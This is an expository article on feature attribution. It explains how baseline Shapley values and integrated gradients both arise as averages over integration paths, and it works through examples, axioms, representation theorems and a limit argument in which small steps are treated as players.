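# Shapley Values and Path-Integral Gradient Attribution: How the Two Families of Methods Are Related

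## The attribution problem, Shapley values and integrated gradients

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It assigns each input feature, such as a pixel in an image or an entry on a loan application, a number that represents its share of the output. Two families of attribution methods come from game theory. One uses the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. The other adds up the model's gradients along a path between two inputs, and its best-known member is integrated gradients (IG).

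Suppose a bank's model turns an applicant's income, existing debt and years in the current job into a credit score, and one applicant scores 42. Explaining that score requires a comparison. Compared with an applicant who scores 70, this applicant falls short by 28 points, and an attribution might assign −20 to income, −12 to debt and +4 to time in the job. The signs show that the applicant's job history helped, but income and debt hurt by more.

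The model is a function $f$ of $n$ features that produces one number, such as a classifier's score for one class. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) use the term *explicand* for the input being explained, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The baseline, $x'$, is the reference input. An attribution is a list of $n$ numbers that divides the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features.

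The baseline is an input that represents the absence of a cause. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give this as their reason for including a baseline in the definition of attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They suggest an entirely black image for image models and, for text models, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words.

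### Two shortcuts that fail

If $f$ is linear, with coefficient $b_i$ for feature $i$, the obvious division gives feature $i$ the amount $b_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The division is less obvious when the effect of one feature depends on the values of others.

One shortcut is to mask one feature at a time and record how far the output falls. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed that this fails for the logical expression 1 OR 1. Masking either input alone leaves the result at 1, so both inputs get zero attribution and the result is left unexplained.

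Another shortcut uses the gradient, the list of a function's partial derivatives. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The shortcut multiplies each feature's rate at the explicand by the feature's change from its baseline value. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, tried this on a firm's spending on an imported good, which is the product of the amount it buys, the unit price in foreign currency and the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. The shortcut attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, for a total of 130.5. The total is too large because the rates at the endpoint are much higher than the rates along most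 of the way there.

The gradient can also be zero even when the output has changed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though the output is higher than it was at $x = 0$.

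### The Shapley value

The Shapley value repairs the first shortcut by measuring a feature's effect in the company of every possible combination of the others. For this it needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule that gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $S$ is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the change that comes from adding $i$. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features and $|S|$ for the number of features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted sum of its marginal contributions:

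$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets containing one other feature, and 1/3 for the set containing both.

These weights look arbitrary until one pictures the features arriving one at a time, in random order. The second form of the definition averages over all $n!$ orders of arrival:

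$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is an ordering and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the two forms are equal by counting orderings. For a given set $S$, $P_i^{\pi} = S$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ orderings, because the members of $S$ can come in any order before $i$ and the remaining features in any order after it. Grouping the orderings by $P_i^{\pi}$ turns the second formula into the first.

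Neither formula fixes $v$. The simplest choice gives every absent feature its baseline value:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

That is, the features in $S$ take their values from the explicand and the others take theirs from the baseline. The Shapley value for this $v$ is baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi abbreviate to BShap and economists call the Shapley-Shubik method. There are other ways to handle absent features. For example, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define $v(S)$ for their method SHAP as the expected output given the features in $S$.

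Baseline Shapley handles both earlier examples with several features. For 1 OR 1 with a baseline of two zeros, whichever input is changed first raises the result from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2. In the spending example, the price rises by 11, which adds 11 times the product of the amount and the exchange rate at that point. That product is 4 if the price changes first, 5 if only the amount has already changed, 6 if only the exchange rate has, and 7.5 if both have. With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the average product is about 5.67, so the price gets about 62.33. The same calculation gives about 8.58 to the amount and 15.08 to the exchange rate, and the three add up to 86, apart from rounding.

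### Integrated gradients

IG repairs the second shortcut. It keeps the gradient but averages it over the whole straight line from baseline to explicand, where the shortcut took it at one end only:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the explicand. The partial derivative is the model's slope in feature $i$ at that point, and the integral is the average of this slope over the line. The factor in front is the signed change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the explicand. Multiplying the average slope by this change gives an amount in the units of the model's output.

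On the one-input network, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the full change in the output. In the spending example, IG gives 8.58, 62.33 and 15.08, the same figures as baseline Shapley.

IG requires the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point on the line. They usually do in a neural network, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a simple exception. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), the two inputs are equal all along the line. The function has a kink wherever they are equal, so the partial derivatives don't exist at any point on the line and IG is undefined.

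### A product of two features

The simplest case in which features interact is a product, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. With the baseline (0, 0) and the explicand (1, 1), the amount to divide between the two features is $1 - 0 = 1$.

For baseline Shapley, the value function has four entries. With neither feature present it is $f(0,0) = 0$. With only the first it is $f(1,0) = 0$, with only the second $f(0,1) = 0$, and with both $f(1,1) = 1$. When $n = 2$ both weights in the subset formula are 1/2, so

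$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,(0 - 0) + \tfrac12\,(1 - 0) = \tfrac12$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same. In terms of orderings, the feature that arrives first changes nothing and the one that arrives second brings the whole 1. Each is second in one of the two orderings.

For IG, the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. On the straight line both features equal $\alpha$, so the slope starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1:

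$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

Again $\mathrm{IG}_2$ is the same. Both methods give 1/2, but baseline Shapley averages two jumps, of sizes 0 and 1, while IG averages a slope that takes every value between 0 and 1.

The attributions depend on both the model and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey also compute IG for this function with the baseline (1, 0) and get 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second, because only the second feature now differs from its baseline value. Baseline Shapley gives the same attributions.

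### Four shared axioms

Researchers justify an attribution method largely by its axioms, the properties they think any reasonable attribution should have. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan say they took this approach because every empirical test they could think of left it unclear whether an odd result came from the attribution method, the model or the way the test altered the data. Baseline Shapley and IG share four axioms.

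- Completeness: the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This gives each number a meaning in the units of the output, which matters when the output is a quantity such as an insurance premium.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. A forest that averages the predictions of many decision trees should have the average of the trees' attributions.
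- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero. Otherwise someone checking a lending model for use of a forbidden feature could find credit going to a feature the model does not contain.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the explicand and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. Nothing in the problem tells them apart.

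Baseline Shapley satisfies all four. Along any one ordering, each step starts from the output where the last one ended, so the marginal contributions telescope to $f(x) - f(x')$, and averaging over orderings preserves this sum. A feature with no effect has a marginal contribution of zero in every ordering. The formula is linear in $f$ because it contains only sums and differences of values of $f$. Symmetry holds because every ordering can be paired with one in which the two features are swapped.

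IG satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the slopes times the distances add up to the rate at which $f$ changes with $\alpha$, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are both linear. A feature with no effect gets zero attribution because its slope is zero everywhere. Symmetry holds because two features that start equal and finish equal stay equal all along a straight line, and a function that treats them alike has the same slope in both.

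### A common ancestry

Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953 as a measure of what a game is worth to each player before play begins. He proved that exactly one rule satisfies a short list of axioms for games with finitely many players. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, restates this result with the formula over $n!$ orders. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, set out axioms for games with so many players that no single one is significant, which economists were using to model mass phenomena. They gave the full theory in a book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974). For smooth games of this kind, the value is an integral of derivatives along a diagonal line. Economists adapted both ideas to sharing a joint cost among people with different demands, and called the second one the Aumann-Shapley method. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used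 Shapley values to explain single predictions in 2010, and a year later Sun and Sundararajan described Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley as two adaptations of the Shapley value to the attribution problem. Two papers in 2017 brought the methods into wide use in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP and showed that six existing explanation methods had a common additive form, while Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced IG and identified it as the Aumann-Shapley method.

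The same IG paper gives an example where the two methods disagree. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 3), IG attributes the entire change of 1 to the first feature, while baseline Shapley attributes 1/2 to each. Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns players who are either in or out of a coalition. Most features of a machine-learning model can also take values in between, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms in this continuous setting. Why do two methods with a common origin and the same four axioms agree on a product but disagree on a minimum?

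## Shapley values as an average over paths along the edges of a box

Baseline Shapley and IG give different attributions for the minimum function because they follow different paths from the baseline to the explicand. Baseline Shapley changes one feature at a time, while IG changes all the features together. The same formula gives the attributions for both methods and for any other path.

### Attribution along a path

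A path is a curve $\gamma(t) = (\gamma_1(t), \dots, \gamma_n(t))$ that leaves the baseline at $t = 0$ and reaches the explicand at $t = 1$. It can have sharp turns, provided it is smooth between them. The path method for $\gamma$ attributes to feature $i$ the amount

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

The first factor is the model's slope in feature $i$ at the current point, and the second is the rate at which feature $i$ is changing there. Their product is the rate at which the output is changing because of feature $i$, and the integral adds this up along the path. On the straight line, feature $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, and taking this constant out of the integral gives the formula for IG.

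Completeness holds on every path. Adding the attributions of all the features gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt} f\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,dt = f(x) - f(x')$$

The second equality follows from the chain rule and the third from the ordinary fundamental theorem of calculus. Together they give the fundamental theorem for line integrals. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the path, so the attributions sum to the same total on every path, though the individual attributions can differ greatly between paths. Linearity and dummy also hold on every path, for the same reasons as for IG.

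Sun and Sundararajan point out that the attributions depend only on the path's route, not on the speed of travel along it, because a path that covers a stretch twice as fast spends half as long on it.

Researchers have tried many paths. Sarpong and Commey, who treat the path as one of five choices that define an attribution method, list paths that adapt to the model, paths that run through blurred versions of an image, and paths defined by a generative model. New methods still start from the same integral. For example, the background section of *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) presents IG and expected gradients (IG averaged over many baselines) as two instances of it.

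### Walking along the edges

The baseline and the explicand are opposite corners of a rectangle when there are two features, and of a box when there are three. With $n$ features, the box has $n$ dimensions and $2^n$ corners. At each corner, the features in some set $S$ have their explicand values and the rest have their baseline values. The model's output there is $v(S)$, the value function of baseline Shapley.

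An edge path runs from the baseline corner to the explicand corner along $n$ edges of the box. Each edge changes one feature from its baseline value to its explicand value. The features can change in any order, so there are $n!$ edge paths, one for each ordering.

Consider the edge path for an ordering $\pi$, on the stretch where feature $i$ moves. Every other feature $j$ is standing still, so $\gamma_j'(t) = 0$ and $j$ gains nothing on this stretch. Feature $i$, in turn, gains nothing on the other stretches. Its whole attribution comes from a single edge, and along that edge $f$ is a function of one variable. Write $P$ for the set of features that have already moved. The integral is then

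$$A_i^{\pi} = \int_{x'_i}^{x_i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i = v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)$$

The integral of the slopes along the edge equals the difference between the model's outputs at two neighboring corners, which is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ in the ordering $\pi$. Averaging this contribution over all $n!$ orderings gives the Shapley value. Baseline Shapley is therefore the average of $n!$ path methods, while IG is the path method for one diagonal of the same box.

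Sun and Sundararajan had already defined the Shapley-Shubik method by these paths in 2011. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) spells out the step from gradient integrals to differences of outputs. It uses a version that averages over many baselines, each with its own box.

The box picture does not apply to conditional Shapley, which uses SHAP's value function, because that function gives an expected output, which is generally not the model's output at any corner. Conditional Shapley is still an average over feature orders. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes Shapley values in general as an average over discrete paths on which features change one at a time from unobserved to observed.

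Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree on $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 3) because they use different paths. On the diagonal, $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ everywhere after the baseline, so only $x_1$ has a nonzero slope and it gets the entire change of 1. On the edge paths, whichever feature moves second gets the entire change, as with the product of two features, so each feature gets 1/2 on average.

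Ward and colleagues also note that because baseline Shapley uses only paths along the edges, rescaling a feature nonlinearly leaves its attributions unchanged. Take the product $x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), and suppose a data set records the first feature as its square, $u = x_1^2$. The model becomes $\sqrt{u}\,x_2$. Its outputs at the four corners are the same as before, so baseline Shapley still gives 1/2 to each feature. IG now raises $u$ and $x_2$ at the same rate, which is a curved path in the original units, and gives 1/3 to the first feature and 2/3 to the second.

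### The cube of a sum

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (5, 1). The outputs at the four corners are

$$f(0,0) = 0, \quad f(5,0) = 125, \quad f(0,1) = 1, \quad f(5,1) = 216$$

so the amount to divide is 216.

On the edge path that moves $x_1$ first, the output rises from 0 to 125 while $x_1$ moves and from 125 to 216 while $x_2$ moves. The attributions are 125 and 91. On the edge path that moves $x_2$ first, the output rises from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ moves and from 1 to 216 while $x_1$ moves, which gives 215 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Baseline Shapley is the average of the two:

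$$\phi_1 = \frac{125 + 215}{2} = 170, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{91 + 1}{2} = 46$$

For IG, the straight line is $(5t, t)$, on which $x_1 + x_2 = 6t$. Both partial derivatives are equal to $3(x_1 + x_2)^2$, which is $3(6t)^2 = 108t^2$ on the line. Feature 1 travels a distance of 5 and feature 2 a distance of 1, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 5\int_0^1 108t^2\,dt = 5 \times 36 = 180, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1 \times 36 = 36$$

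The function gets steeper as the sum grows, so a feature gets more credit when it moves later. When $x_2$ moves last, it gets 91 for a change of one unit, which raises its average above the 36 it gets from IG.

Another path comes from serial cost sharing, an economic method that Ward and colleagues also discuss. All features advance at the same rate, and each stops when it reaches its final value. Here the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then along the top edge to (5, 1). The output rises to 8 on the first leg, and the two features share that 8 equally because they move together. The remaining 208 goes to $x_1$.

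| Path | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edge path, $x_1$ first | 125 | 91 |
| Edge path, $x_2$ first | 215 | 1 |
| Average of the two edge paths (baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 |
| Diagonal (IG) | 180 | 36 |
| Serial cost sharing | 212 | 4 |

For this function, every path that never turns back gives $x_2$ an attribution between 1 and 91, the values from the two edge paths. This is because the slope in $x_2$ increases with $x_1$, and while $x_2$ changes, $x_1$ stays at its lowest value on one edge path and at its highest on the other.

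### Why cost-sharing methods are averages over paths

Economists settled whether methods unrelated to paths can satisfy the same basic axioms in cost-sharing problems. In such a problem, agents demand quantities $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of some good, $f(x)$ is the joint cost of supplying them, and a method divides that cost among the agents. The baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing. The cost never falls when someone demands more, and no agent's share can be negative.

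Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. A monotone path is one on which no feature ever turns back: each moves only from its baseline value toward its explicand value. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof of this representation theorem. In symbols,

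$$A_i(x, x', f) = \int A_i^{\gamma}(x, x', f)\,d\mu(\gamma)$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over monotone paths from $x'$ to $x$. For baseline Shapley, $\mu$ puts weight $1/n!$ on each edge path. For IG it puts all its weight on the diagonal. The average can also run over infinitely many paths.

The distribution over paths may depend on the baseline and the explicand, but not on $f$. This excludes methods that use the model's gradients to choose a path. Such a method may use different paths for $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$, so its attributions are not guaranteed to be linear in the model.

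The argument is easiest to follow when demands are whole numbers, as in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003). Moulin and Vohra first drop the dummy axiom and show that every additive method is a weighted average of simple schemes. Each scheme raises the demands from zero to $x$ in steps and charges the extra cost of each step to one agent. Without the dummy axiom, that agent need not be the one whose demand rose. For example, a method can still divide the cost in proportion to demands. If demands are (5, 1) and the cost depends only on the second agent's demand, this method charges the first agent 5/6 of the cost.

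The dummy axiom rules this out. Suppose that in some step agent $j$'s demand rises but the scheme charges agent $k$. Take a cost function that is 0 until $j$'s demand reaches its new level and 1 from then on. Only $j$ affects the cost, yet $k$ pays all of it under this scheme. Shares are never negative, so no other scheme in the average can cancel the charge, and the average also charges $k$, which violates dummy. Every scheme in the average must therefore raise one agent's demand at a time and charge that agent for it, which makes the scheme a monotone path on a grid. Moulin and Vohra credit Y. T. Wang with first proving, in 1999, that dummy leaves only averages of these paths.

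If every demand is 0 or 1, the grid consists only of the corners of a box. A path must then add the agents one at a time, so each path is an ordering of the agents, and the remaining methods are the random-order values. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) defines a random-order value by drawing an ordering from some probability distribution and giving each agent its expected marginal contribution. The Shapley value is the case in which all orderings are equally likely, and it is the only random-order value that satisfies symmetry. If demands can also take values between 0 and 1, paths can pass through the interior of the box, including along the diagonal.

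In *Partially symmetric values*, Haimanko (2000) proved a parallel result for games with a continuum of players. He weakened the symmetry axiom so that it applies only among players of the same type, and showed that, under a condition on the types, the values satisfying the resulting axioms are averages over random paths.

### Why the theorem fails for models

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues cited Friedman's theorem to claim that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the theorem applies to attribution because cost sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline at zero. In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan had written only that they suspected an analogous result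 held for attribution.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim is false if it refers to the monotone paths of Friedman's theorem. A cost never falls as demand rises, but a model's output can fall when a feature increases. By completeness, some attributions must then be negative, so the rule against negative shares must be dropped. Without that rule, the remaining axioms allow paths that are not monotone.

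Their counterexample uses $f = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 0). The path makes a detour around the unit square:

1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), $x_2$ rises while $x_1$ is 0. The product stays at 0, so neither feature gets anything.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1), $x_1$ rises while $x_2$ is 1. The product rises from 0 to 1, and $x_1$ gets 1.
3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), $x_2$ falls while $x_1$ is 1. The product falls back to 0, and $x_2$ gets −1.

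The attributions are 1 and −1. They add up to zero, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies the other axioms because every path method does. But a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) can't change $x_2$, so it has to follow the bottom edge, where the product is always 0. It therefore gives both features zero, and no weighted average of monotone paths can give 1 and −1.

If the explicand differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output changes, completeness implies a nonzero attribution for that feature on monotone paths, because the unchanged features get nothing, but not on paths in general. Lundstrom and colleagues point this out about the 2017 paper, in which Sundararajan and colleagues derived the nonzero attribution from completeness without requiring a monotone path. In a variation on Lundstrom and colleagues' example, with $f = x_1 x_2 - x_1$, the same detour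 gives 0 to $x_1$, the only feature that differs, and the entire change of −1 to $x_2$.

The axioms also don't limit the size of the distortion. For the product with explicand (1, 1), Lundstrom and colleagues consider a path that circles the square clockwise $k$ times before taking the diagonal. Each lap adds 1 to the first attribution and subtracts 1 from the second, so the attributions are $\tfrac12 + k$ and $\tfrac12 - k$. With ten laps, they are 10.5 and −9.5, although the function's value changes by only 1. Requiring that attributions not depend on a feature's unit or zero point doesn't exclude such paths, because the same loop can be stretched to fit any box.

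### The repair

Lundstrom and colleagues restore the theorem with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. A function $f$ is non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$ if its output never falls along any monotone path between them. The axiom requires that no feature get a negative attribution when $f$ is non-decreasing in this sense, because moving a feature toward its explicand value then never lowers the output, and there is no decrease to attribute to any feature.

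The detour violates the axiom because $x_2$ gets an attribution of −1 even though the product is constant along the bottom edge of the square, and so non-decreasing from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

With this axiom added, the theorem holds for models that can rise and fall. For any fixed baseline and all models with continuous derivatives, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The proof turns the model into a cost function:

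1. Shift and reflect the features so that the baseline is at zero and no feature of the explicand is negative.
2. Add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. This is possible because the model's slopes are bounded on the box. For $x_1 x_2 - x_1$ on the unit square, adding $x_1$ is enough.
3. Apply Friedman's theorem to the sum.
4. Subtract the linear function's attributions, which are the same on every path, and undo the shift and reflections.

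The result extends to networks with kinks, such as those with ReLU or max functions. The distribution over paths stays the same, provided that the attribution exists and almost none of the paths run along a kink for any length of time. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate both results and use them as the first step in characterizing IG.

Sun and Sundararajan used a similar condition in 2011. They required that if the function never decreases in a variable, the attribution to that variable not have the opposite sign to the variable's change. They proved that for multilinear functions, which are linear in each variable separately, every attribution method that satisfies this condition, additivity and a slightly stronger form of dummy is a weighted average over edge paths.

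Non-decreasing positivity is hard to object to for input features, but paths that turn back have a use inside a network. One can attribute an output to the neurons of a hidden layer by moving the input in a straight line and following the neurons' activations. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the path these activations trace may not be monotone.

Without the new axiom, an attribution method need not be an average over monotone paths. They conjectured, but did not prove, that it is still an average over paths of some kind, as long as the lengths of the paths have an upper limit. The limit is necessary because an average over paths that make more and more laps around the square can fail to converge.

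## How splitting features into small steps turns Shapley values into integrated gradients

The paths of baseline Shapley follow the edges of the box because each feature changes from its baseline value to its input value in a single step. If each feature instead changes in many small steps, and the steps of different features come in random order, the paths run through the interior of the box and most stay near the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi use this construction to explain in what sense IG extends the Shapley value.

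### Steps as players

Cut the change in each feature into $m$ equal steps of size $(x_i - x'_i)/m$, and treat every step as a player. With $n$ features there are $nm$ players. When $k$ of feature $i$'s steps are present, the feature has the value

$$x'_i + \frac{k}{m}(x_i - x'_i)$$

whichever $k$ steps they are. The value function is the model's output at the resulting point. Compute the Shapley value of every step, then add up the $m$ values that belong to each feature. With $m = 1$ this is baseline Shapley.

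Each ordering of the steps is now a walk on a grid inside the box, from the baseline to the explicand, in which every step moves toward the explicand. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (5, 1), baseline Shapley attributes 170 to the first feature and 46 to the second, while IG attributes 180 and 36. With $m = 2$, the first feature has two steps of 2.5 and the second has two steps of 0.5. The four steps have 24 orderings, but swapping two steps of the same feature doesn't change the walk, so there are six different walks, all equally likely.

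| Order in which the features move | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 125 | 91 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 155 | 61 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 188.75 | 27.25 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 166.25 | 49.75 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 200 | 16 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 215 | 1 |
| Average | 175 | 41 |

The top and bottom walks are the two edge paths. They made up the whole average at $m = 1$ and make up a third of it here. With ten steps per feature, only two of the 184,756 walks are edge paths, so a random walk follows one about once in 92,000 times.

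### Why the walks gather around the diagonal

The walks are easier to analyze if, as Neyman describes, each step gets an arrival time drawn at random between 0 and 1, independently of the other steps. All orderings are still equally likely, so the Shapley values don't change.

At time $t$, each step has arrived with probability $t$, so the fraction of feature $i$'s $m$ steps that have arrived has mean $t$ and variance $t(1-t)/m$. The standard deviation is largest at $t = 1/2$, where it equals $1/(2\sqrt{m})$, which is 0.5 with one step per feature, 0.05 with 100 steps and 0.005 with 10,000. As $m$ grows, the walks therefore concentrate around the diagonal, on which every feature has completed exactly the fraction $t$ of its change at time $t$.

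Now consider one step of feature $i$ that arrives at time $t$. It changes the output by roughly its own size times the model's slope in feature $i$ at the point that the walk has reached. If the slope is continuous, it is close to the slope at the point on the diagonal a fraction $t$ of the way along. Since $t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the step's expected contribution is approximately

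$$\frac{x_i - x'_i}{m} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Feature $i$ has $m$ such steps, and $m$ times this expression is $\mathrm{IG}_i$. For smooth models, the approximation error goes to zero as $m$ grows, so the limit is IG.

The attributions can converge faster than the walks. The standard deviation of the walks around the diagonal shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, but when the slopes change smoothly, deviations on opposite sides of the diagonal largely cancel. The remaining error is proportional to the variance of the deviations, so it shrinks like $1/m$.

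### The numbers for the cube of a sum

For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ the random arrival times give an exact formula. Let $s$ be the size of one step, and let $Y$ be the total size of the other steps that have arrived by the time this one does. The step raises the output by

$$(Y + s)^3 - Y^3 = 3sY^2 + 3s^2Y + s^3$$

All the steps together add up to 6. Write $Q$ for the sum of their squares. If the step arrives at time $t$, then $Y$ has mean $t(6 - s)$ and variance $t(1-t)(Q - s^2)$, and the mean of $Y^2$ is the variance plus the square of the mean. Averaging over $t$ replaces $t$ by 1/2, $t^2$ by 1/3 and $t(1-t)$ by 1/6. The expected increase, which is the step's Shapley value, is therefore

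$$s(6-s)^2 + \tfrac12 s(Q - s^2) + \tfrac32 s^2(6 - s) + s^3 = s\left(36 + \tfrac{Q}{2} - 3s\right)$$

Suppose the first feature has $m_1$ steps of size $5/m_1$ and the second has $m_2$ steps of size $1/m_2$, so that $Q = 25/m_1 + 1/m_2$. Adding up each feature's steps gives

$$\phi_1 = 180 - \frac{12.5}{m_1} + \frac{2.5}{m_2}, \qquad \phi_2 = 36 + \frac{12.5}{m_1} - \frac{2.5}{m_2}$$

With the same number of steps $m$ for both features, these become $180 - 10/m$ and $36 + 10/m$. The attributions are 170 and 46 for $m = 1$, 175 and 41 for $m = 2$, and 179 and 37 for $m = 10$, and they approach the IG values of 180 and 36 as $m$ grows. They add up to 216 for every $m$ because they are sums of Shapley values.

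### What counts as one feature

The formula also covers uneven splitting. If only the first feature is in steps, its total goes from 170 to 176.25 with two steps and approaches 182.5 in the limit, which overshoots IG. The second feature still makes its whole move in one jump, at a random moment while the first one glides from 0 to 5. The average size of that jump is

$$\int_0^1 \bigl[(5t+1)^3 - (5t)^3\bigr]\,dt = 33.5$$

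which leaves 182.5 for the first feature. Splitting only the second feature has the opposite effect and takes the first feature's total down from 170 toward 167.5. The limit is IG only if the steps of every feature become small.

Shapley values therefore depend on what counts as one feature. Suppose $x_1$ is a household's income of 5, and another data set lists two partners' incomes of 2.5 each, which the model adds together. The model gives each household the same output either way, but baseline Shapley attributes 170 to the single income and a total of 176.25 to the two partners' incomes. IG attributes 90 to each partner's income, for the same total of 180 as before. The model's slope in each partner's income equals its slope in their sum, so splitting the income into more parts doesn't change the IG total.

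For this function, we can also get IG's answer without going to the limit. Cutting the first feature into five steps and leaving the second whole gives six steps of size 1. The function depends only on their sum, so the six steps are interchangeable and each gets 216/6 = 36. The totals are exactly 180 for the first feature and 36 for the second.

Economists had studied this unit-by-unit division for goods that come in whole units. Sprumont (2005), in *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method*, treats each unit of each good as a separate player, takes the Shapley value of each unit as its price, and charges agents for the units they consume. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* (2004), a working paper, states that this is the only method that satisfies additivity and dummy and never lets agents profit from splitting or merging their demands.

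Under baseline Shapley, agents can lower their total payment by merging. Suppose six agents demand one unit each and the cost is the cube of total demand. Each pays 36. If five of them pose as a single agent with a demand of 5, they pay 170 in total instead of 180, and the sixth agent's payment rises to 46.

However, uniqueness depends on the setting. In *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, Bahel and Trudeau (2013) let the cost depend on both who takes part and how much they demand. For example, a country may lower everyone's costs by letting a pipeline cross its territory, even if it uses no gas itself. They find that infinitely many methods in this setting are immune to splitting and merging.

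IG is immune to splitting but still sensitive to nonlinear rescaling of a feature. The step construction is too when $m > 1$, because it treats any $k$ of a feature's $m$ steps as $k/m$ of its change, and what counts as half of a change depends on the scale.

### Two meanings of "discretize"

Computing IG also involves small steps, but of a different kind. Software generally can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it approximates it with a standard Riemann sum, averaging the gradient at sampled points on the diagonal. The points all lie on one path, and there are no players or orderings.

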